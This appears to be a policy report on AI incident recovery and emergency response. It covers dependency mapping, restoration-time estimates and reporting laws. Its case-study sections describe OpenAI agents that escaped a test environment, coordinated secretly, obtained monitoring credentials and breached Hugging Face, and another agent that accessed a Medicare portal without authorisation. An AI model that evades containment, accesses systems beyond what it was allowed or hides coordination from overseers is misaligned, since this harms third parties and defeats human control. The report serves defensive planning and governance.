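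Large estimates of how much to spend on AI risk itself need similar care. Stanford GSB (2026) reported that the economist Charles Jones used modelling to estimate optimal spending on AI risk mitigation at 1% or more of American GDP, over $310 billion a year, and at more than 20% in some scenarios. He reasons that human life is valuable enough to justify spending large sums to avert an existential catastrophe. His estimates do not cover the value of recovering from smaller failures.

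When nobody can estimate the probability, a planner can work backwards from the cost. RAND took this approach in an October 2025 report on what must be true for different kinds of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. The city's recovery programme costs $1 million and would save $40 million in a failure, so it breaks even at a 2.5% annual risk. Officials can then debate whether the risk is above or below 2.5%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. They can investigate the $40 million directly by finding out which services depend on the system and how many days each would take to restore.

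## Assessing what depends on AI and how long repair would take

To assess a city's dependence on AI, officials would list the services that residents cannot do without, identify the AI systems and suppliers each one depends on, and decide how long people could manage if the service stopped. They would then estimate how long each service would take to restore. The city has a gap to close wherever restoring a service would take longer than people could manage without it.

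### Finding the systems behind a service

The list should name what residents receive, such as a housing payment on the first of the month, because an inventory of software leaves things out. The city would remember the AI system that assesses claims, but it might forget the login system staff use to approve the payment file, or the tax authority's income data, without which the AI system cannot assess anyone. The AI system also depends on the company that sells it, the company that developed the underlying model, the cloud provider that runs the model, and the data centre's supplies of power, water and network capacity. For each of these, officials need to record which services would stop without it, who could repair it and what could replace it.

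Suppliers hold much of this information. The British industry body techUK observes that most organisations running essential services buy AI instead of building it, so its paper *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* treats the purchase as a valuable checkpoint. A city can demand a list of subcontractors before it signs, while the supplier still wants the contract. In the same paper, techUK asks the British government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists asset mapping among the things the American AI sector lacks because the government does not formally recognise the sector as critical infrastructure.

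The map should also cover suppliers who might withdraw a service that still works. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) note in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that Facebook's eight-day ban on news content in Australia in 2021 disrupted public health communications during the pandemic.

Dependencies that several services share are the hardest to find. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications at once, and Gandhi and colleagues cite losses of more than A$1 billion. Someone assessing only the police would have seen one security product among many. With AI, a city might buy a second claims system from another company as a backup and never learn that both run on the same model. The industry's concentration makes this more likely. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*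 (2026), ARI warns that a single attack on the AI supply chain could affect many industries in turn.

The shared component may even be something nobody bought. In October 2026, AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used in about 70% of websites. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* recounts that many sites, including government ones, went offline while their operators fixed the flaw. A list of suppliers would probably not have included PHP.

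Counting outages is a poor way to measure such dependence. In November 2026 a series of failures grounded flights across the United States and interrupted banks and Microsoft services. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas, an official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, compared the week of the failures with the previous 52 and found that outages were up only "a little bit". But a few of that week's outages stopped services that millions of people relied on.

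A map also needs a way to rank what it contains. A US executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies 90 days to assess AI risks to critical infrastructure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the 17 resulting assessments for six activities it considered essential, from documenting a method to matching countermeasures to risks. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found that all 17 listed uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely a harmful event was, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm. GAO attributed this partly to incomplete guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which accepted a recommendation to improve it. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected in March 2027.

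Those six activities do not include estimating restoration time, so an agency could complete all of them without knowing whether a water utility would need a day or a month to recover.

### Setting the recovery time objective

A recovery time objective is the longest time an organisation allows itself to restore a service after it stops. Engineers can estimate how fast they can work, but the officials responsible for the service have to set the objective, because it depends on how much harm people suffer while they wait. For the benefit office, they should consider the worst day of the month. A payment one day late may cause little trouble in the second week but lead to bank charges or missed rent in the first.

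The recovery time objective for a computer system usually has to be shorter than the time people can wait, because staff still have to clear the backlog once the system is running, according to the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) from the American standards agency NIST. If households can manage for 30 hours and the bank needs 6 hours to handle a late payment file, the system has to be working again within 24 hours.

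### Estimating restoration time

Suppose a storm cuts the power to the benefit office and the local network exchange. Restoring power takes 12 hours. The network then takes 6 hours, the login system 8 and the application that assesses claims 10. Each depends on the one before, so restoration takes 12 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 36 hours, which is 12 hours too long.

The city can easily miss this gap. If officials ask each team how long its own repair takes, the longest answer is 12 hours, half the objective. Each answer is accurate but leaves out any time the household has already gone without payments before that team can start work.

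The table compares some investments the city could make. The generators serve both the office and the network exchange and start within an hour. A standby login system takes 2 hours to bring into use. Rehearsing the rebuild and keeping the software and instructions ready shortens the work on the application to 4 hours.

| Investment | Power | Network | Login | Application | Total hours | Against the 24-hour objective |
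|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 36 | 12 over |
| Generators | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 1 over |
| Standby login | 12 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 6 over |
| Rehearsed rebuild | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 6 over |
| Standby login and rehearsed rebuild | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 24 | Just met |
| Generators and rehearsed rebuild | 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 5 to spare |

No single purchase is enough to meet the objective. Two of the pairs are, but the pair without generators leaves no margin. If every step takes a quarter longer than planned, recovery takes 30 hours with that pair, but 23 hours and 45 minutes with generators and a rehearsed rebuild, which still meets the objective.

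The generators save time only if they cover the exchange as well. With a generator at the office alone, the lights come on after an hour, but the network team still waits 12 hours for grid power and the total remains 36. The general rule is that a component's finishing time is its own repair time plus the finishing time of the slowest thing it needs:

Fⱼ = tⱼ + max(Fᵢ), taken over every component i that j needs

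Here tⱼ is the repair time for component j and Fⱼ is the hour at which it works again. The city can also use the rule to see what it could gain by rearranging the work. If engineers had emergency accounts that let them rebuild the application before the login system returned, both jobs could start at hour 18, and the service would be back at hour 28 instead of 36. This might need little new equipment. A standby login system would then save no time, because the application would be the slower of the two jobs.

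Each kind of failure needs its own estimate. After a faulty AI update, the power and network still work, and the delay comes from finding the fault (say 6 hours), obtaining an earlier version from the supplier (4), rebuilding the application (10) and checking its decisions against old claims (6), for a total of 26 hours. The generators don't help here, but the rehearsed rebuild cuts the total to 20 hours. Officials who make estimates for several kinds of failure can look for investments that help in most of them.

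Estimates also go wrong when several organisations count on the same backup. Suppose the forty cities that use this supplier have each hired the same engineering firm, which promises to rebuild the application in 10 hours. The firm has five teams, so it can keep its promise to any one city. But if an update breaks all forty systems at once, the firm can rebuild only five at a time, and the last five cities wait 80 hours. The same mistake can happen within one city if the benefit office and the housing office name the same twelve caseworkers as their fallback. To catch it, someone has to add up all the claims on each backup. For the forty cities, that has to be a regional or national authority, because no city can see the others' contracts.

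### When power and AI need each other

In the storm example, power returns first and the AI system last. Pendleton and colleagues, in their December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, describe how AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the American electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also needs data centres, which use power and water, and telecommunications to carry its data.

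This can leave restoration without a starting point. If grid operators need an AI system to balance supply and demand, and the system's data centre needs the grid, neither can restart without the other. Generators at the data centre only postpone the problem until their fuel runs out. Operators can break the loop if they can run one side without the other, for instance because enough engineers know how to restart the grid by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to displace human labour, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. The loop could then become much harder to break, even if the equipment stays the same.

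An assessor can look for loops by asking whether each service's operators could restart it with everything else switched off. In *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, calls for operators to map and stress-test the systems that make AI possible, so that the failure of one component does not spread to the rest.

The Carnegie study also claims that the time for affordable changes is short. Pendleton and colleagues think that today's investment in AI is large enough to support the added cost of resilience, but that changes will become difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is built into critical infrastructure. They point to utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. AI adoption is moving fast. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts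 investment in new American data centres at more than $500 billion and reports that more than 90% of federal workers use AI or plan to.

The claim is most convincing for choices that are hard to undo, such as where a data centre gets its power, what a ten-year contract allows a city to demand, and whether a utility keeps its experienced operators. It is less convincing for restoration procedures tied to one model, because these soon go out of date. A city with little money could start with the map, the contract terms and the staff, and write detailed procedures only for systems it expects to keep.

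### Assessing a whole country

A city's restoration estimate depends on engineers being available, and during a national emergency they may not be. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to describe such wider conditions, usually for a country, using three constructs. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a given risk. Coping capacity is the resources and systems that let it absorb a shock, respond and recover in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce or prepare for the risk over the medium and long term, so it includes some prevention.

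Assessors can't observe these constructs directly, so they have to choose indicators for them. They first work out how a harm would unfold and which conditions would make it better or worse, then look for something measurable that reflects each condition. Recovery from a cyberattack, for example, requires skilled people, so one condition is the number of cybersecurity professionals. As a proxy, Gandhi and colleagues use the number of developers registered on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The data can come from statistics, questionnaires that officials fill in, or outside experts.

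They tried the framework on Australia for two risks, the misuse of advanced AI in cyberattacks and in chemical or biological attacks. The table gives some of their results for cyberattacks.

| Construct | Indicator | Result for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees reporting cyberattacks | 30.5%, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Vulnerability | Population using the internet | 97.1% |
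| Coping capacity | Developers on GitHub | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
| Coping capacity | National response centre | One, open day and night |
| Adaptive capacity | Businesses reporting preventive measures | 70% |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies meeting required security practices in 2024 | 15% |

The last figure shows an obvious weakness, and Gandhi and colleagues list government security practices among the areas where Australia could improve. Most of the other figures are harder to interpret. The researchers had no target or comparable results for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's capacity was adequate, and they did not calculate an overall score. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only that one country does better than another.

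The coping indicators are the most relevant to recovery, but they are weak evidence of how fast it would be. A response centre may be open all night and still have too few people to help forty cities, and many GitHub users have never repaired a damaged system. No indicator in the table measures how much essential services depend on AI. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that later versions could cover overreliance on AI and AI failures in financial markets. They left out loss of control because they thought the existing definitions were too undeveloped to support an assessment.

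### Assessing what a company contributes

In August 2026 Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They asked how a company's decisions affect society's capacity, rather than how well the company protects itself. A company can increase vulnerability by placing agents in critical services, and can add to coping capacity by giving customers a way to stop an agent, see what it did and repair the damage.

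Their version has 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity. They drew most of them from risk-management recommendations that experts at the University of California, Berkeley had marked as high priority. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and assigned 142 excerpts to the indicators. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes a lot about AI governance, which would make gaps in its documents more informative.

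The documents covered resilience best where it also helps to sell products, as with identity controls for agents, capability tests and security tools. They were weaker on areas where a commitment might conflict with the company's commercial interests, including emergency shutdown, public reporting of incidents and redress for people harmed. They also described a progression from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", which, in the view of Simons and colleagues, makes society more vulnerable.

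The finding on remediation matters most for recovery. Remediation had 15 matching excerpts, among the most of any indicator, but Microsoft's documents mainly used the word to mean fixing a technical security problem. They made no firm commitment to compensate people harmed by an agent, so a scorecard that counted mentions would have rated Microsoft well on something it had not promised.

The case study covers only what one company has published, so the company may have commitments it hasn't made public, and its published commitments may not work in practice. The judgements on shutdown are also less clear-cut than they appear in the summary. Simons and colleagues write that the documents contain no discussion of rapid intervention, yet their evidence table includes a Microsoft security tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents. Another reader might have scored that indicator differently,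 and Simons and colleagues propose testing whether independent assessors agree.

### Checking scores against real events

Neither version of the framework has a record of predicting how well a society recovers. Experience with pandemics shows why that matters. Gandhi and colleagues used the Global Health Security Index for much of their Australian assessment of biological risks. In 2019 the index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, but COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans. Najmul Haider and co-authors found no correlation between countries' scores and how quickly they detected cases or how many people died early in the pandemic in 2020.

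Later work found more support for the index. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and co-authors, some of whom had helped produce the index, adjusted for differences in age and for deaths that countries had failed to report. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, although the United States remained an exception. The index therefore seems to measure something real, but showing this took a pandemic and several years of analysis, and the high US score was still falsely reassuring. AI indicators have had no comparable test. Simons and colleagues suggest comparing companies' scores with incident databases to see whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents.

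A city can start checking its own estimates much sooner, because small outages happen every year. If the network team expected to need 6 hours but took 9 to fix an ordinary fault, the 36-hour estimate becomes 39. Recovery with generators and a rehearsed rebuild would then take 22 hours instead of 19, and a standby login system with a rehearsed rebuild would no longer meet the objective.

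## Organising the emergency response

The city's engineers estimate that they can repair the benefit system in 26 hours, but those hours start only once somebody has noticed the fault and told them to fix it. Damage from AI can begin weeks earlier. The emergency response has to close this gap and stop the event from spreading, so that the repair teams have a stable situation to work on.

The standards agency NIST issued its current incident-response guidance, SP 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025. The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases: prepare; detect and analyse; contain, eradicate and recover; review. The new version follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Three of them (govern, identify, protect) are continuous preparation, and the other three (detect, respond, recover) deal with the incident. NIST dropped the cycle partly because recovery from a serious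 attack can take months, and an organisation shouldn't wait until the end to act on what it has learned. The guidance covers cybersecurity, but its steps also suit failures of AI systems that involve no attacker.

### From the first alert to the handover

Suppose the faulty update reaches the benefit office at 6 a.m. The system keeps running and reports no errors, because the software cannot distinguish a wrong rejection from a right one. The first sign is a run of phone calls from tenants. Somebody has to connect those calls with the day's rejection rate, which has tripled.

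Two caseworkers check 50 of the morning's rejections by hand and find that 35 are wrong. They still don't know the cause, because a bad update, an intruder and corrupted income data from the tax authority would all look the same at this point. Holding back the payment file helps in all three cases, so the response doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis.

The office then notifies the bank, the national authority and the supplier. Notifying the supplier matters more than with ordinary software, because the supplier may hold the logs and earlier versions of the model, and may be the only one who knows whether 39 other cities have the same fault.

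Declaring an emergency gives officials powers they don't normally have, such as giving people cash before assessing their claims. NIST advises organisations to define the criteria for declaring an incident in advance and to name one lead for each incident. The city might declare an incident when more than 5% of a day's decisions are wrong. Its incident lead must be able to switch the system off at once, even if the supplier objects. If all forty cities have the fault, the national government should take over, because somebody has to decide which city gets the supplier's engineers first.

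To limit the spread, the lead turns the system off and tells the housing office and the tax authority to stop copying its records. Staff save the logs and note the model's exact version, because a supplier can replace a model overnight. The first public message can go out before anyone knows the cause, as long as it tells families where to get cash that day, what officials don't yet know and when they will report again.

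NIST also advises setting criteria for when recovery begins. In the benefit office, the lead could hand over once the errors have stopped, giving the recovery team a list of affected households, the date of the last records staff believe are correct, and an end date for each emergency measure. The response team would stay on call in case the fault returns.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The dates on which the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems and lost access come from Hugging Face's account, which Dubach summarises in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

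| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a hacking evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, responders find that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
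| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
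| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved, including a copy it had first missed |

The timeline supports the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI detected the activity on 27 June and verified where it came from, but it had no rule that made agents coordinating through a message board grounds for stopping a test. Even after 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered.

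On 5 July responders took the service offline, preserved its data, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Then the evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents had internet access again. The responders had treated the event as a flaw in one piece of software and fixed it, but the resumed evaluations used the same kind of agents, which still tended to look for a way out. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

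The events of 19 July show how little time responders may have. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, and at 17:37 staff began to stop the evaluation. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that the agents gained administrator control of several computing clusters at Hugging Face in under 13 hours. Waiting for senior managers to meet before stopping an agent is too slow, so the person on call at the weekend needs the authority to stop it. That person also needs a separate way to communicate, because responders cannot rely on a tool that the agents may be able to reach. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

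For a week, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI learned on 19 July that its agents had misbehaved, without knowing that they had been inside Hugging Face's systems. The companies made the connection because OpenAI's responders had kept files from an outside account that the agents used. The responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response. If the responders had deleted the files, the two investigations might have stayed separate for longer.

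Hugging Face's first notice also shows how to inform the public early. As Dubach recounts, the company reported that a limited set of internal data and credentials had been accessed, and left open the effects on customers and partners. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Two days later Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complained that OpenAI, the developer, had published far less than Hugging Face, the victim.

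On 26 August, OpenAI published its full account, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files. But OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the alert of 27 June, the repairs of 5 July and everything OpenAI did after 19 July. The independent review is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account to judge the quality of its emergency response.

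### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without anyone noticing. While researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

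| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June – 12 August | 54 | Nobody notices, until OpenAI finds the breach in a review of old test and training runs |
| 12 August – 10 September | 29 | OpenAI investigates and tells nobody in Australia |
| 10 – 15 September | 5 | The agency reads the warning, verifies it and takes the portal offline |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it earlier. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then sent its warning to a mailbox where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that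 attackers now need about 10 hours to exploit a newly found weakness. If he is right, an attacker who had found the same weakness would have had time to exploit it before anyone read the warning.

The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, at 5.30 p.m. and switched the portal off at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute was an afterthought. An official in the minister's office asked whether anyone had contacted it, since "we will get asked when they were advised".

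This escalation followed from the agency's rating. A cybersecurity team that judged the intrusion by the data at risk would consider it minor, because the portal held aggregate statistics, and had no reason to alert a minister urgently. But its cause made it the first known case of its kind in Australia, and other agencies needed to check their own websites. A severity scale for AI incidents should therefore also consider whether the same system could be doing this elsewhere.

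The agency also hoped to control when the news came out, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would go public alone. Secrecy is reasonable while a security flaw remains unfixed, because publicity can attract attackers. This reason was much weaker once the portal was offline, but the prime minister did not announce the breach until 24 September.

In this case the delays appear to have done little direct harm. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's review found no access to patient records. The damage was mostly to trust. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that on 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia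 might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written.

That admission is worrying for anyone who plans an emergency response, because a private company holds the evidence and has to search for it. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day using AI to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. It has notified over 100 organisations worldwide, Information Age reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Live monitoring is faster. Kwon said alarms during testing had let OpenAI warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

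### What developers must report

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides benefits claims. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York has the RAISE Act.

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
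|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed with the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 |
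| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The postponement comes from an amending law that took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Signatories to the voluntary code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

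The thresholds for reporting an incident matter as much as the deadlines. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic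 risk. New York's definition is similar.

The Medicare breach probably meets none of California's definitions. It is also doubtful whether the European reporting duty applies, because the breach did little harm and involved an unreleased model, while the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. California's fourth category might cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Even when these laws apply, they require developers to report to a regulator. A developer could comply fully with California's law by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services and leave others to notify the Australian government.

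Even a law that covered the Medicare breach would have shortened only part of the delay. If the reporting period had started on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the warning forward by 14 days and a 72-hour limit by 26. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before that, because nobody can report a breach they haven't found. Reporting deadlines therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor, since developers would otherwise have an incentive not to look for problems.

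Australia may go further. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, a new AI safety regulator and work on a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report promptly, though the government has yet to set the reporting deadline. That protection is sensible, since developers hold most of the evidence and fear of prosecution gives them a reason to delay reporting while they keep checking the facts.

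Cybersecurity law already has a way to reconcile speed with accuracy, which is to require reports in stages. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and health, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller assessment within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that assessment. An early warning of this kind can be two sentences long. If OpenAI had sent two sentences in August, Services Australia could have switched off the portal while both sides were still working out what had happened. However, a regulator that receives hundreds of early warnings needs enough staff to read them promptly, and checking a mailbox once a day would be too slow.

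### Plans for an AI emergency

Reporting laws help governments learn of AI incidents but don't specify how to respond. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the US federal government to prepare for fast-moving AI threats as it does for terrorism and pandemics, where planners also cannot know what form the next event will take.

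In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation among AI companies. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

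The two events of 2026 support the case for agreeing thresholds in advance. When OpenAI's responders traced the activity on 27 June, they had no agreed threshold for stopping the evaluation. OpenAI now plans severity-based triggers for attempts to get around boundaries and for unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans clear rules on who may pause a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. But a response plan that starts only with a full loss of control would not have been used in either event, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down at moderate cost and so had not lost control in the sense used here.

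The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a graded scale that rises from isolated incidents at level 2, through consistent patterns across different deployments at level 3 and measurable harm at level 4, to a fundamental failure of control at level 5. A government that wants to intervene before people suffer therefore has to require action at the lower levels, such as a phone call at level 2 and a joint technical team at level 3. Some responses at the upper levels would shut down infrastructure and do serious damage themselves, which is a reason to reserve them for the gravest cases.

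Chatham House concentrates on tools that governments can prepare before a crisis. One is the off-the-shelf agreement, which negotiators draft in calm conditions and adopt when an emergency creates the political will. The precedent is the amendment to phase down HFC gases, which existed in draft for years before states adopted it in Kigali in 2016. This example is encouraging for treaties but offers little guidance on the first days of an emergency, when there is no time to ratify one. Draft agreements are best suited to setting rules after a crisis, which is Chatham House's main interest.

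Its domestic proposals would help sooner. Governments would pass laws giving officials emergency powers under predefined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems, under court supervision and with strict transparency. National AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises, and allied countries would form joint teams of technical experts. In the Medicare case, emergency powers could have shortened the wait for Australian officials, who on 17 September had to schedule a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later. But these powers are easy to abuse, and a vague trigger such as "serious AI risk" would make it easier for a government to use them against a company or critic it dislikes. A trigger that a judge can check, such as confirmed unauthorised access to systems in two or more agencies, is safer.

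Several groups also want governments to name contact points that can be reached day and night. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for an AI emergency playbook that borrows from existing crisis plans. In exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran for RAND (*Infinite Potential*, 2025), participants facing an imagined AI-driven attack named three priorities: rapid technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. A contact point is the least expensive of these proposals. It would have saved Australia at least a day and a half in September, and a developer that has to warn 100 organisations in many countries needs a list of numbers to call.

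After a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Chatham House compares such arrangements between rival powers to the Moscow–Washington hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

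If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's website in June instead of an Australian one, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company and suspected the American government. Washington could have used the channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident, but only if it knew. OpenAI itself did not know for 54 days, and it was still checking for the next 29. A hotline between governments therefore depends on how well each government communicates with its own developers. Each side must also be willing to believe the other's denial, even though a guilty state would make the same one.

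### Acting early on weak evidence

The person who receives the first alert rarely knows whether it is real. The choice is easier to analyse as one between pausing the system while staff check and letting it run while they check. Let q be the probability that the alert is correct, h the harm per hour from a faulty system that keeps running, and c the cost per hour of a pause. Over T hours of checking, letting the system run costs q · h · T on average, and pausing it costs c · T. Pausing is better when

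q > c / h

The length of the check doesn't affect how likely an alert must be to justify a pause, because the harm avoided and the cost of pausing both grow by the hour. If the benefit system does $500,000 of harm an hour when faulty, and a pause costs only $10,000 an hour because caseworkers step in, the lead should pause on any alert with more than a 2% chance of being correct. Without caseworkers, a pause might cost $100,000 an hour, which would raise the threshold to 20%.

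At a 2% threshold, 49 out of 50 pauses can be false alarms and the policy still breaks even. But the formula leaves out how false alarms affect the officials and staff who have to respond to the next one. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Tornado warnings go to the public, whereas most AI alerts would go to a few trained staff, who can learn from each check. The finding is therefore a good reason to set a much higher threshold for alarming the public than for quietly pausing a system. The threshold for accusing a foreign government should be higher still, because an accusation is hard to withdraw.

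The formula also assumes that whoever decides counts all of the harm. A pause on 27 June would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, while most of the harm from carrying on fell on Hugging Face two weeks later. A company that weighs only its own losses will set its threshold for pausing too high, even if its staff are careful and honest. This is another reason for developers to agree triggers with outsiders in advance. The on-call staff may still have made a reasonable decision given what they knew. To judge that, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI itself describes the early signals as clearer in hindsight.

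The same threshold should apply to switching a system back on. After the repairs of 5 July, OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the evaluations resumed within two days. If the chance that agents would find another way out was still above the level that justifies a pause, the evaluations should have stayed off. The benefit office would face the same decision once its supplier delivered a corrected model.

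## Keeping essential services running and restoring them

While the benefit system is switched off, households still need their money, and the repair may take longer than the 26 hours the engineers estimated. The city needs a fallback that can start within hours and run for weeks. Meanwhile, the engineers have to find records they can trust and rebuild the system without reintroducing the fault.

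### Choosing a fallback

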